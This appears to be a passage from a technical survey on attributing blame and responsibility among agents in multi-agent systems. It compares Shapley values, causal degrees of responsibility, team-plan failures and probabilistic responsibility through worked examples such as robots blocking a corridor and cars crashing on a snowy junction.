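Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a world of 64 squares where two agents control one vehicle. Agent 1 steers, and Agent 2 can override it with the best move, at a penalty of 0.05. Ordinary squares carry a penalty of 0.01, dangerous squares carry a penalty of 0.5, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Agent 1 follows the best policy with probability 0.4 and otherwise follows a flawed one that partly ignores the danger.

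Agent 2 plans its overrides from an estimate of how often agent 1 follows the best policy. If the estimate is correct, agent 2's policy is the best it can do for the team, so a rule with performance monotonicity must give it the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did this, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, which coincide for two agents, did not. Agent 2 could therefore reduce its Shapley blame by planning from a wrong estimate.

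In the second experiment, four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 each move to the upper or lower level of a graph at every step. The team gains 1 per step if the weights of the agents that choose the lower level add up to at least a set threshold, and loses 1 otherwise. The threshold is 1, 7, 9 or 10, depending on the version. All four agents always choose the upper level, so at least one, two, three or four of them, respectively, would have to change to avoid the loss.

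For this set-up, the five formulas give the totals below, as percentages of the inefficiency. These totals agree with the pattern that Triantafyllou and colleagues describe.

| Fewest agents that must change | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation | Marginal contribution | Max-efficient rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 400% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 125% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
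| 3 | 100% | 75% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Average participation assigns the least blame when the most agents have to change together. This is a serious weakness when it is used to report who contributed to a harm, or in a planner that weighs blame against lost time. It matters less with a lexicographic ordering, which depends only on how an agent's options rank by harm.

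### When the agents' policies are uncertain

All five rules need to know what each agent would do in every state. In practice a program may have only recordings of the agents, which fit many policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that it has a set of plausible policies that includes the true one, and they require that uncertainty never raises an agent's blame:

β̂ᵢ ≤ βᵢ

where β̂ᵢ is the blame calculated under uncertainty and βᵢ is the blame under full knowledge. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's view that letting ten guilty people escape is better than making one innocent person suffer.

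Suppose a camera shows that A and B are in the corridor but not whether C is. If C is absent, this is Case I and the Shapley shares are 6, 6, 0 and 0. If C is present, this is Case II and the shares are 4, 4, 4 and 0.

The simplest method is to pick the more likely case and calculate the shares for it. If the program wrongly picks Case I, it gives A and B shares that are each 2 too high. A second method picks the plausible joint policy with the best result for the team, which guarantees that the total isn't too high. But the harm here is 12 in both cases, so this method can make the same mistake.

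The third method calculates each agent's lowest blame over all the plausible policies. A and B receive 4 each, and C and D receive nothing. No robot receives too much blame, but the total is only 8 for a harm of 12.

Finding that minimum exactly can be hard, so the experiments use a lower bound. For each group S, the program takes the worst plausible result with agent i in the group and subtracts the best plausible result without i, even if the two come from different policies. In the camera example, this reduces the blame on A and B from 4 to 2 each, so the total blame is a third of the harm.

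In the experiments, the simple estimate typically assigned agents too much blame, and the excess grew with uncertainty. The consistent version of the Shapley value never assigned too much, but it assigned less blame as uncertainty grew. Average participation stayed closest to its values under full knowledge, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. The consistent versions of marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when uncertainty was small.

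The protection also takes longer to compute. On a laptop, Shapley values for the graph took about 2 seconds with known policies and about 92 seconds with the consistent method. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that assigning too little blame also has a drawback, because smaller penalties give agents less reason to behave well.

### When every group has to be checked

Without information about the structure of a harm, a program needs Δ(S) for all 2ⁿ groups of agents, which is about a million groups for twenty robots.

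This calculation is unnecessary for the corridor, because the penalty depends only on how many large shelves are inside, so the robots carrying them are interchangeable. By symmetry, invariance and efficiency, if k robots block the corridor, each receives 12/k of the blame. If two of 100 robots are in the corridor, those two receive 6 each and the other 98 receive nothing, unlike under RECON.

Shapley values for separate harms can also be added together, so a program can divide each corridor's penalty among the robots in it and then total each robot's shares. The Shapley value scales to very large fleets when the harm depends only on how many agents are in each of a few places.

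If the agents aren't interchangeable, a program can sample random orders instead of using every order. In Case II, sampling 1,000 orders estimates A's share of 4 with a standard error of about 0.18, however many other robots there are. The shares from every sampled order add up to exactly 12, and a bystander's share is always 0, so the estimates still satisfy efficiency and invariance. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which calculates a share for each agent at each time step, found that with four agents and five steps, estimates from 1,000 samples typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 would mean identical proportions) with the exact values.

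With 100 robots, however, 1,000 orderings require up to 100,000 evaluations of the harm. That is easy if each evaluation means counting shelves, but not if it means rerunning a traffic simulation.

### Delays in path finding

A delay that spreads is one harm that does require simulation. A robot that falls behind can block a second robot, which then holds up a third. *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2023) divides the blame for such delays among *fault events*, the moments when a robot moves too slowly or too quickly. The harm is the largest delay of any robot at the end of the run. To find a group's Δ(S), a program simulates the run again without the faults in that group.

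Their approximation, diagnosis-directed blame attribution, looks for *useful repairs*, groups of up to k faults whose removal reduces the delay. It calculates Shapley shares within each useful repair, adds up each fault's shares across the repairs, and rescales these totals to sum to 1.

Natan and colleagues tested it on 58,320 simulated problems with 8 to 12 robots on an empty 12 × 12 grid, and compared it with exact values and an earlier sampling method. They measured error as the Euclidean distance from the exact shares. The table shows the results for k = 4.

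| Fault events | Exact: time | Sampling: time | Sampling: error | Useful repairs: time | Useful repairs: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 s | 0.06 s | 0.147 | 0.04 s | 0.112 |
| 10 | 1.7 s | 0.7 s | 0.153 | 0.5 s | 0.133 |
| 13 | 36.2 s | 3.5 s | 0.156 | 1.6 s | 0.146 |

Over all the problems, the average error was 0.130 for useful repairs and 0.151 for sampling. Moving about 9% of the total blame from one fault to another would produce an error of 0.130. That seems accurate enough to find the main causes of a delay but not to rank faults with similar shares.

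The repair method's lead in accuracy shrinks from 0.035 with 6 faults to 0.010 with 13, so it may disappear on larger problems. Sampling can also get as close to the exact values as time allows, but the repair method doesn't converge to them because it ignores groups whose removal doesn't help.

The choice of k is especially important for overdetermined harm. With k = 1, the method took 0.006 seconds but had an average error of 0.376. In Case II, it would find no useful repair with k = 1 because at least two robots have to change. Eleven robots in the corridor would require k = 10.

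Natan and colleagues also assume that the plans are sound and that only deviations from them cause delays. Joint side effects can occur without deviations, so to apply the method to them, a designer would have to treat each robot's planned route or load as the event to undo.

### Collisions between simulated vehicles

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply the Shapley value to road accidents. For each group of vehicles and each moment before a crash, their program calculates how likely a crash would have been if that group had taken the safest action, the other vehicles had repeated their recorded actions, and all of them had then driven as safely as possible. It adds up each group's probabilities across these moments, computes Shapley values from the totals and rescales them to sum to 1. Niu and colleagues call the result a degree of responsibility, a term that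 has a different meaning in work on causal models.

They recreated three types of accident in the driving simulator CARLA:

| Accident | Shares | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two cars driving side by side hits a pedestrian | 1 for that car, 0 for the other | 3.0 s | 6.7 MB |
| A car making a U-turn hits a motorcycle while an SUV drives nearby | 0.5 for the car, 0.5 for the motorcycle, 0 for the SUV | 88.5 s | 115.3 MB |
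| An SUV joining a highway hits a truck | 1 for the SUV, 0 for the truck | 1.6 s | 5.4 MB |

The U-turn accident has the structure of Case I because either the car or the motorcycle could have stopped in time. None of the three resembles Case II.

The third vehicle only doubles the number of groups from four to eight, yet the U-turn took about 30 times as long as the accident with the pedestrian. Most of the extra time probably goes into finding the safest actions. Two vehicles on 12 road sections with up to four actions each have at most 2,304 combinations of positions and actions, while three vehicles on 8 sections have up to 32,768. A faster way to estimate Shapley values would not speed up this step.

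Niu and colleagues propose two shortcuts but report no errors or run times for either. The first keeps only the vehicles that could have made a crash noticeably less likely by changing their own actions alone, then divides the blame among them. Screening time grows only linearly with the number of vehicles, but the shortcut has the same weakness as the difference reward. In Case II, no robot would pass the test, so the shortcut would assign no blame.

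The second shortcut ignores vehicles that are far away. If the influence of other vehicles shrinks by a constant factor γ with each step of distance in a graph of neighbours, then considering only neighbours up to k steps away leaves an error of at most a constant times γᵏ⁺¹. With γ = 0.5, each further step halves this bound. The shortcut can still detect overdetermined harm as long as the vehicles involved are close together, as they are in the corridor.

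A driver can also receive a high share of the blame without breaking a traffic law. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a crash in which one driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the collision, while the other could probably have avoided it by exceeding the speed limit. A method that assigns blame based on what each driver could have prevented puts more blame on the second driver.

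### Better estimates from fewer simulations

The newest general methods come from research on explaining machine-learning predictions, which treats input features as the "agents". They apply to any harm that a program can evaluate for a chosen group. For example, *Agents that Matter* (2026) studies how the set-up of these calculations changes each agent's share in multi-agent systems, including teams of language models.

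Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, get more out of each evaluation. Their program first evaluates a random sample of groups and fits a simple function f to the results, choosing a type of function whose Shapley values are quick to compute exactly. It then uses the sample to estimate the Shapley values of what f gets wrong, and adds them:

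φᵢ(Δ) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(Δ − f)

Here φᵢ is agent i's Shapley value. The equation is exact, and only the last term needs estimating. If f fits well, that term is small, and so is the error in estimating it. Every evaluation also contributes to the estimates for all agents. The same approach works for the Banzhaf index.

The function f can be linear or built from decision trees. In a linear function, each agent makes the same difference whatever the others do, which is wrong for the corridor. A decision tree can represent the corridor exactly by checking whether at least two of A, B and C have switched.

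On eight datasets, the tree version's error was up to 11 times lower than with sampled orders and up to 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP, previously the best method. The tree version does worse than older regression methods when only a few groups can be evaluated. The tests used 10 to 640 evaluations per feature, so a comparable calculation for 100 robots would take 1,000 to 64,000 simulations.

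Later comparisons are more mixed. *Verified SHAP* (2026) checked estimates for neural networks against exact values and found that the accuracy of the tree version varied widely between datasets. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes a polynomial alternative that captures interactions between features, but its computation grows with the square of the number of polynomial terms. *ShapleyOG* (2026) introduces another estimator and ranks seven methods on 15 problems. As the number of evaluations grew, the average rank of Witter and colleagues' method improved from 3.9 to 3.1, while Leverage SHAP's worsened from 3.1 to 3.7. With the most evaluations, Witter and colleagues' method still ranked anywhere from 1.6 on one problem to 5.2 on another.

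These comparisons use machine-learning models, not robots or vehicles, so the gains may not carry over to joint side effects. Unlike sampled orders, the fitted methods can also give a small share of blame to an agent that made no difference. If a fleet has many such agents, a designer could first remove those that could not have affected the harm in any combination, such as robots that never came near the corridor.

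## Responsibility in causal models and team plans

The Shapley value divides a given amount of harm among agents. Another approach first establishes who caused the harm, and then how close each agent came to determining whether it happened. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) expresses that closeness as a number, the degree of responsibility.

### Structural equations

A causal model describes a situation with variables and structural equations, which define some variables in terms of others. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, a program replaces that variable's equation with the new value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

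For the corridor, let L(A) be 1 if A carries a large shelf and 0 if it carries a small one, and likewise for the other robots. H is 1 if the corridor is blocked. Positions stay fixed, so the equation for Case I is

H = L(A) ∧ L(B)

and for Case II

H = [L(A) ∧ L(B)] ∨ [L(A) ∧ L(C)] ∨ [L(B) ∧ L(C)]

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the agent's action. In Case II this test finds no cause at all. Chockler and Halpern therefore use a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl that permits other changes first. Roughly, an action is a cause if some set of changes elsewhere would leave the harm in place but make it depend on that action. The degree of responsibility is then

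1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of such changes. It is 0 for an action that is not a cause.

In Case I, the harm already depends on A's shelf, so k is 0 and A's degree is 1. The same is true of B. In Case II, if B had a small shelf, A and C would still block the corridor, but giving A a small shelf too would then open it. So k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2, and the same holds for B and C. D's degree is 0 because no combination of shelf swaps makes the harm depend on D's shelf.

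These degrees of responsibility add up to 2 in Case I and 1.5 in Case II, so they are not shares of the harm. In Chockler and Halpern's example, each voter has a degree of 1/6 for an 11–0 election victory, because five others would have to switch before that voter's vote could decide the result. After a 6–5 victory, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Multiplying the corridor figures by the penalty of 12 would penalize the robots a total of 24 in Case I, as the difference reward does, and 18 in Case II.

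The degree is more useful as a measure of how many agents have to change. A degree of 1/2 means that A can prevent the harm only if one other robot changes too.

The outcome has to be a yes-or-no event, and the choice of event affects each robot's degree of responsibility. Suppose the penalty is 12 for every pair of large shelves, so that Case II incurs 36. Each robot's degree is still 1/2 for the event "there is a penalty", but it is 1 for the event "the penalty is at least 36", because any single swap lowers the penalty to 12.

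The measure also fits human judgement fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged members of a group playing a triangle-counting game. A modified version of the measure predicted their judgements better than a simple counterfactual test. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes the match as qualitative.

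### How the choice of variables changes the answer

Including the order of events in a causal model can change the degree of responsibility. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Each throw has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if the model records only who threw. Adding whose rock hit the bottle makes Suzy's throw the only cause, with a degree of 1.

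Suppose A and B had already blocked the corridor when C drove in. A model that includes the order of arrival gives A and B a degree of responsibility of 1 each and C a degree of 0. This model describes what happened more accurately but is less useful for prevention, because if A had carried a small shelf, B and C would have blocked the corridor a moment later. The simpler model, which gives all three robots 1/2, correctly shows that two of them have to change. Chockler and Halpern also describe a stricter variant that excludes impossible combinations of values, which lowers A and B to 1/2 each but leaves C at 0.

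Adding the robots' positions as variables can make a bystander responsible. In Case I, C is outside with a large shelf. If we move C into the corridor and A out of it, the blockage depends on C's shelf. That takes two changes, so C's shelf gets a degree of responsibility of 1/3, although it did not contribute to the actual blockage. Halpern later modified the definition to allow holding other variables only at their actual values, which makes C's degree 0.

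Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, since a vote has a degree of 1 whether it decides a 1–0 election or a 100–99 one. They also consider a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a degree of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because the porch would have held without either load. To make the heavier load count for more, they propose a weighted version:

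weight of X / (weight of X + weight of the other changes)

This doesn't separate the two people here, since no other changes are needed and both still get a degree of 1. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, either load alone would break it, and the degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1. In the corridor, such weights could represent the widths of the shelves, but they would matter only in overdetermined cases like Case II.

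### Blame when agents don't know about each other

The degree of responsibility assumes that everyone knows the facts. Chockler and Halpern use the word "blame" for a second quantity, which takes account of what an agent believed before it acted. It is the expected degree of responsibility:

blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation) · (probability of that situation)

The sum is over all the situations the agent considered possible. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who has it. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

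Suppose all the robots enter the corridor at the same time, and A believes that each of the other three independently has a 10% chance of being there. A's degree of responsibility would be 1 with one other robot inside, 1/2 with two and 1/3 with three. These cases have probabilities of 0.243, 0.027 and 0.001, so A's blame for entering is about 0.26.

If A doesn't know that the other robots exist, its blame is 0, even if it blocks the corridor. This is a serious gap for joint side effects, which often arise because designers test each agent alone. Two robots from different companies could block the same corridor, and neither would be to blame if neither knew about the other.

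Chockler and Halpern's way around this is to use the beliefs the agent should have had. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know about this danger, the blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the danger is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, which makes the blame high. For the robots, someone would likewise have to decide whether each company should have looked up the other's schedule, because the formula doesn't determine what an agent should have known.

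The same calculation works with beliefs formed after the event. Suppose that spraying a field raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and the neighbour catches one. In a third of such cases, the neighbour would not have caught the cold without the spraying, so the blame is 1/3. If a cold costs the neighbour $300, this suggests damages of $100.

### Groups that could have coordinated

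Agents can also all escape blame when their beliefs are correct. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of the 100 fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish, concludes that restraint is pointless, and overfishes too. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compares the probability of the harm under an agent's action with its probability under the alternatives. Under this definition, each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0, although together they caused the fish to die out.

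Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the group. They compare what happened with what the group could have arranged, and reduce the result if arranging it would have been costly:

group blameworthiness = δ · (N − extra cost) / N

δ is the amount by which the alternative lowers the probability of the harm. The extra cost covers both coordination and the changed actions, and counts as zero if the alternative is cheaper. N sets how much weight costs get. The group's score is the highest value over all feasible alternatives. If the fishermen share no language, coordination is so costly that the score is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on fines, it is high.

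In Case II, suppose N is 100 minutes and coordination takes no time. Two detours add six minutes and keep the corridor open, so the group's score is 94/100, or 0.94. Friedenberg and Halpern divide this score with the Shapley value, which gives A, B and C about 0.31 each. If coordination added another 44 minutes, the group's score would fall to 0.5 and each robot's to about 0.17.

In the worked example, a committee of seven rejects a bill everyone wants to pass. The bill needs four votes, but five members vote no because they benefit personally from doing so. Member 1 believes each of the others has a 60% probability of voting yes. Each person who joins in applying social pressure raises everyone's probability by 5 percentage points, at a cost of 100, and member 1 could switch to yes at a further cost of 2,000. The table shows how the scores change with a member's beliefs or vote.

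| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's score | Member's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | Switching vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | Pressure adds only 3 points per person | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | Pressure costs 150 per person | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | Others vote yes with probability 40% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | Voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Member 2 scores higher than member 1 because changing member 2's vote would have cost less. Member 3 scores slightly higher than member 1, even though the group's score is lower, because a member's own vote matters more when pressure on others is less effective. Member 6 voted for the bill but still scores above 0 because that member could also have pressured others.

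Each row uses a different member's beliefs and costs, so the values in the last column aren't shares of a single total. A designer setting penalties for a fleet would need to choose one set of beliefs for all the robots.

The cost of coordinating is hard to estimate for fishermen, and Friedenberg and Halpern concede that it may be impossible to fully model how people come to cooperate. The cost should be much easier to estimate for robots that exchange messages through a known network. However, Friedenberg and Halpern's definition covers only one action per agent, so it doesn't apply directly to plans with many steps.

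There is also a philosophical objection to dividing the group's score among the robots. David Cooper compares collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a certain amount of each. On this view, the group's score may be meaningful even if no division of it is. A planner still needs a number for each robot, which is a reason to treat the numbers as a tool for steering the robots rather than as findings about what each one did.

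### When a team plan fails

Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, extend the degree of responsibility to plans with many tasks. A team plan lists the tasks, the agent assigned to each, and the order in which they have to happen. For every task t, the causal model has a variable for whether t is enabled, one for whether its agent intends to do it, and one for whether the agent performs it. The central equation is

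performed(t) = enabled(t) ∧ intended(t)

A task is enabled if the agents have performed a set of earlier tasks that together provide everything it needs, and no other task has since undone their results. If several sets of earlier tasks would each be enough, the equation joins the sets with "or".

Suppose contractor 2 has to prepare a road, contractor 1 then has to lay cables for traffic signals, and contractor 2 finally has to surface the road. Suppose also that neither does any work. Contractor 2 failed to do two tasks, but contractor 1 never had the chance to lay the cables, so nobody can tell whether contractor 1 was willing to do it.

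An agent's degree of responsibility is m/k, where k is the number of failures in a cause of the overall failure and m is the number of those that belong to the agent. If there are several causes, the agent gets the highest value. If contractor 1 was willing, the cause consists of contractor 2's two failures, so contractor 2's degree is 2/2 and contractor 1's is 0. If contractor 1 was unwilling, the cause has three failures, so contractor 2's degree is 2/3 and contractor 1's is 1/3. If the probability that contractor 1 was unwilling is p, contractor 1's expected degree is p/3. Alechina and colleagues suggest presuming that agents were willing unless there is evidence against it, which makes p equal to 0.

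How hard these degrees are to compute depends on whether the plan contains alternative ways to enable a task. Alechina and colleagues call a plan postcondition minimal if every task has only one minimal set of earlier tasks that can enable it. Such a plan fails if any required task is missing, and there is a single cause, which contains all the failures. Computing the degrees then only requires counting the failures, which takes polynomial time.

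If tasks can be enabled in several ways, the program may have to search through combinations of failures, and deciding whether an agent's degree is at least m/k is NP-complete. This is still easier than for causal models in general, because team plans produce equations without "not". Performing one more task therefore never makes success less likely, which makes it quick to check whether a proposed set of failures is a cause.

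For joint side effects, the designer first has to add "the corridor stays open" to the team's goal, because every robot in the corridor carries out its plan and there is otherwise no failure to explain. In Case II, any two of A, B and C could take detours. That makes three alternatives, so the guarantee of polynomial time doesn't apply, although counting shelves would solve this particular problem quickly. If all three robots drive in, each has a degree of 1/2, as before.

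If the plan instead assigns the detours to A and B, it leaves no alternatives. When both fail to take them, A and B each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and C, whose task was to use the corridor, has 0. Agreeing on a plan in advance thus makes the computation easy and settles who has to give way, provided the robots can be brought to agree.

### Two cars on a snowy junction

The methods above mostly treat the results of actions as certain. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Chunyan Mu and Muhammad Najib allow for chance. They start from the scholar Richard Wright's legal test, the necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares the same test with structural equations.

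An agent passes the NESS test if it belongs to a set of agents whose behaviour guarantees the harm, but the other agents in the set would not guarantee it on their own. In Case II, A and B together block the corridor whatever C does, but B alone does not, so A is a necessary element of a sufficient set. B and C pass for the same reason, and D does not pass.

This yes-or-no test fails when agents randomise. If a car has even a small chance of stopping, no set of agents guarantees a crash, so no agent counts as responsible. Mu and Najib therefore measure how much each agent adds to the probability of the harm.

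In their example, two cars approach a junction on snow. If they brake, car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6. They crash if neither stops. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep the group's actual behaviour and let the other cars do whatever makes a crash least likely. If neither car brakes, the results are as follows.

| Cars that keep their behaviour | What the others do | Probability of a crash |
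|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both brake | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Car 1 | Car 2 brakes | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | Car 1 brakes | 0.2 |
| Both | – | 1 |

Car 1's Shapley value is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is 0.64. Car 2's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is 0.24.

Car 1 bears more responsibility because its brakes work better, so its failure to brake raised the chance of a crash more. The two figures add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and nobody bears responsibility for that. If both brake and still crash, each car's responsibility is 0.

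### Choosing strategies with responsibility in mind

Mu and Najib then let each agent i take its responsibility into account when it chooses a strategy. Its utility is

uᵢ = expected payoff − λ · Dᵢ

where Dᵢ is its degree of responsibility and λ is the weight on it. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, as in congestion games.

The method represents each strategy by the probabilities of its actions. An agent will randomise between two actions only if both give it the same utility, which produces a set of equations to solve. Mu and Najib state that an equilibrium can be computed in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Computation time may still grow exponentially, and they report no run times.

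The proof requires an agent's utility to be linear in its own probabilities. This holds for the cars, because braking is always the other car's best response. If the others' best response changes with the agent's own probabilities, responsibility depends on the minimum of several linear functions, which is generally not linear. The proof doesn't address this case, so it probably covers fewer problems than the paper suggests.

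Their worked equilibrium, in which car 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and car 2 with probability 0.625, is also unreliable because it uses formulas that give both cars a responsibility of 0 when neither brakes. This contradicts the values of 0.64 and 0.24 above.

Recalculating from the listed payoffs gives a different result. Car 1 gets 3 for braking and 2 for not braking, while car 2 gets 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. A crash adds −3 to car 1's payoff and −1 to car 2's, and λ is 10. Car 1 always brakes, since braking is safer and has a higher payoff. If car 2 also brakes, the probability of a crash is 0.12 and car 2 gets 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. If car 2 doesn't brake, the probability rises to 0.2 and its responsibility is 0.08, so it gets 3 − 0.2 − 10 × 0.08 = 2. Car 2 therefore doesn't brake, and λ would have to exceed 24 to change that.

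The corridor shows what such a utility does in an overdetermined case. Suppose A, B and C each want to minimise their minutes plus λ · Dᵢ, and the corridor takes 10 minutes while the detour takes 13. If all three are in the corridor, each has a responsibility of 1/3 and will leave only if λ is above 9. If two are inside, each has a responsibility of 1/2 and will leave if λ is above 6. If λ is 8 and the robots don't randomise, two kinds of outcome are stable, one with a single robot in the corridor and one with all three blocking it. So responsibility can break the deadlock of Case II, but the weight has to be higher when more robots share the harm, because each then gains less by leaving.

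### Anticipating responsibility before acting

An equilibrium is of limited help to robots that can't communicate, since they may not know which one the others will follow. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) proposes a method that doesn't require predicting what others will do. Before acting, an agent checks whether a plan could make it responsible for a harm under any of the plans the others might follow.

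They distinguish several kinds of responsibility. An agent is actively responsible if its actions guarantee the harm, and passively responsible if it could have prevented the harm while everyone else acted as they did. It is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group that brings the harm about, a definition close to the NESS test. In Case II, A is contributively responsible, but not actively or passively.

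In their example, a car reaches a junction without knowing whether a second car has already crossed. If both move at once, they collide. Only moving could make the first car responsible for a collision, so a car that minimises its anticipated responsibility waits.

In the corridor, A, B and C would each reason that they could become responsible only by entering. All three therefore take the detour and the corridor stays open, although none of them could have guaranteed this alone. Parker and colleagues prove that minimising anticipated responsibility can coordinate agents in this way. This works where the considerate reward of Alamdari and colleagues fails, because A no longer assumes that B and C will block the corridor anyway.

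The method is too cautious. Its three detours add nine minutes, when two detours adding six minutes would have been enough. It also ignores how likely a harm is, so a robot would take the detour even if its chance of meeting another robot were one in a million. Chockler and Halpern's expected degree of responsibility avoids this problem but requires probabilities.

The choice between kinds of responsibility matters once agents learn what others will do. If A finds out that B and C are certain to enter, it no longer anticipates passive responsibility, because it can't prevent the harm. If A tries to avoid only passive responsibility, it drives in. Contributive responsibility still gives it a reason to stay out.

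*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker) compares two ways of choosing a plan based on anticipated responsibility with optimistic and pessimistic ones. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) extends the approach to agents with several values.

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (2025) adds a stronger form of passive responsibility, which applies only if the agent had an alternative that was never worse and sometimes better. It also shows that, in the worst case, checking active responsibility takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula that describes the environment.

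### Does this penalise ability?

Several of these methods assign more responsibility to agents that could more easily have prevented the harm. Car 1 bears more because its brakes work better, and committee member 2 bears more because switching would have cost less. This can look unfair because the agent better at preventing harm gets the larger penalty.

This result is often right for a planner. If one car has to brake, it should be the one that will probably stop, and if one robot has to take a detour, it should be the one that loses least by it. The penalty also applies only to ability that an agent doesn't use. In the snow example, a car that brakes has a responsibility of 0, however good its brakes are.

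But using an ability can be a burden, and the same agent may bear it every time. For example, a robot with a short detour would always give way to robots with long ones. That may not matter if one company owns the whole fleet and only the total delay counts. If the robots have different owners, the owner of the robot that always gives way has a fair complaint.

Different owners may also decide what their agents can do. Suppose car 2 gets perfect brakes, but still neither car brakes. By Mu and Najib's formula, car 2's responsibility rises from 0.24 to 0.6, while car 1's falls from 0.64 to 0.4. An owner who doesn't intend to brake can therefore reduce their car's responsibility by giving it bad brakes. Judging each car by the brakes it should have had would remove this incentive. Chockler and Halpern similarly judge the doctor by what a doctor should have known.

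## Harm that builds up over time

Ruts in soft ground and chemicals on a reef remain after the agents leave, unlike a blocked corridor, which opens again as soon as the robots move away. The harm at any moment therefore depends on what the agents did earlier as well as what they are doing now. The planning methods above mostly account only for the present.

### Damage as a shared quantity

A simple model uses one number, D, for the damage so far. Every agent can raise it, and some of it may heal:

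D′ = max(0, D + Σ uᵢ − r)

Here uᵢ is what agent i adds in the current step, r is the recovery per step, and D and D′ are the current and next damage levels. The joint penalty is 0 until D passes a threshold. If each agent adds little, D stays below the threshold when any one of them works alone, so the harm is a joint side effect.

Suppose five robots each cross a patch of soft ground three times, and there is a one-off penalty of 30 if the accumulated crossings, D, exceed ten. If the robots make all fifteen crossings in one day, they damage the ground and incur the penalty. If each robot crosses once a day for three days, and each night's recovery reduces D by three, D reaches only 5, 7 and 9 on successive days. Waiting can therefore prevent this kind of harm without any robot changing its route.

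The robots' current positions no longer determine the penalty. A robot alone on the patch does no harm on the fourth crossing but incurs the full penalty of 30 on the eleventh.

Adding D to each robot's state is the obvious repair, but it breaks transition independence because B's crossings then change A's local state. If the robots also can't fully observe one another, the problem falls into the general decentralized class, whose difficulty was described earlier. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) describes a search algorithm that runs out of time even on small problems of this kind.

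If the ground never recovers, D is the sum of the robots' own crossing counts. Each robot can keep its count in its local state, where no other robot can change it, so the transitions stay independent and only the penalty links the robots. This also works if a fixed percentage of the damage heals at each step. It fails if a fixed amount heals and D can reach zero, because any healing left over at zero is lost, and the amount lost depends on all the robots' crossings together.

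Choudhury and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that harm is immediate. Even if the state included D, their discount factor of 0.95 would give delayed damage little weight. A penalty of 30 that arrives 50 steps after a crossing counts as only 2.3 when the robot decides whether to cross.

RECON's penalty depends only on the current joint state. In the reef simulation of Rustagi and Saisubramanian, harm occurs when several robots carrying chemical samples are close to coral at the same time, and chemicals from earlier visits don't count. A designer could add D as a changeable global feature, but RECON would then give every robot the same score. If each robot may undo only its own crossings, no robot can lower the penalty. If each may reset D to any reachable level, every robot can lower the penalty to zero. In both cases, a sixth robot that never touched the ground would receive the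 same blame of 5 as the five that did.

### Five robots on soft ground

Removing one robot leaves twelve crossings, which is still too many, so each robot's difference is zero. Removing two leaves nine, which is few enough to keep the ground safe. The harm is overdetermined, as in Case II, although the robots may never be on the patch at the same time.

| Rule | Blame | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0 each | 0 |
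| Blame the eleventh crossing | 30 for one robot, 0 for the rest | 30 |
| Shapley value | 6 each | 30 |
| Degree of responsibility × 30 | 15 each | 75 |

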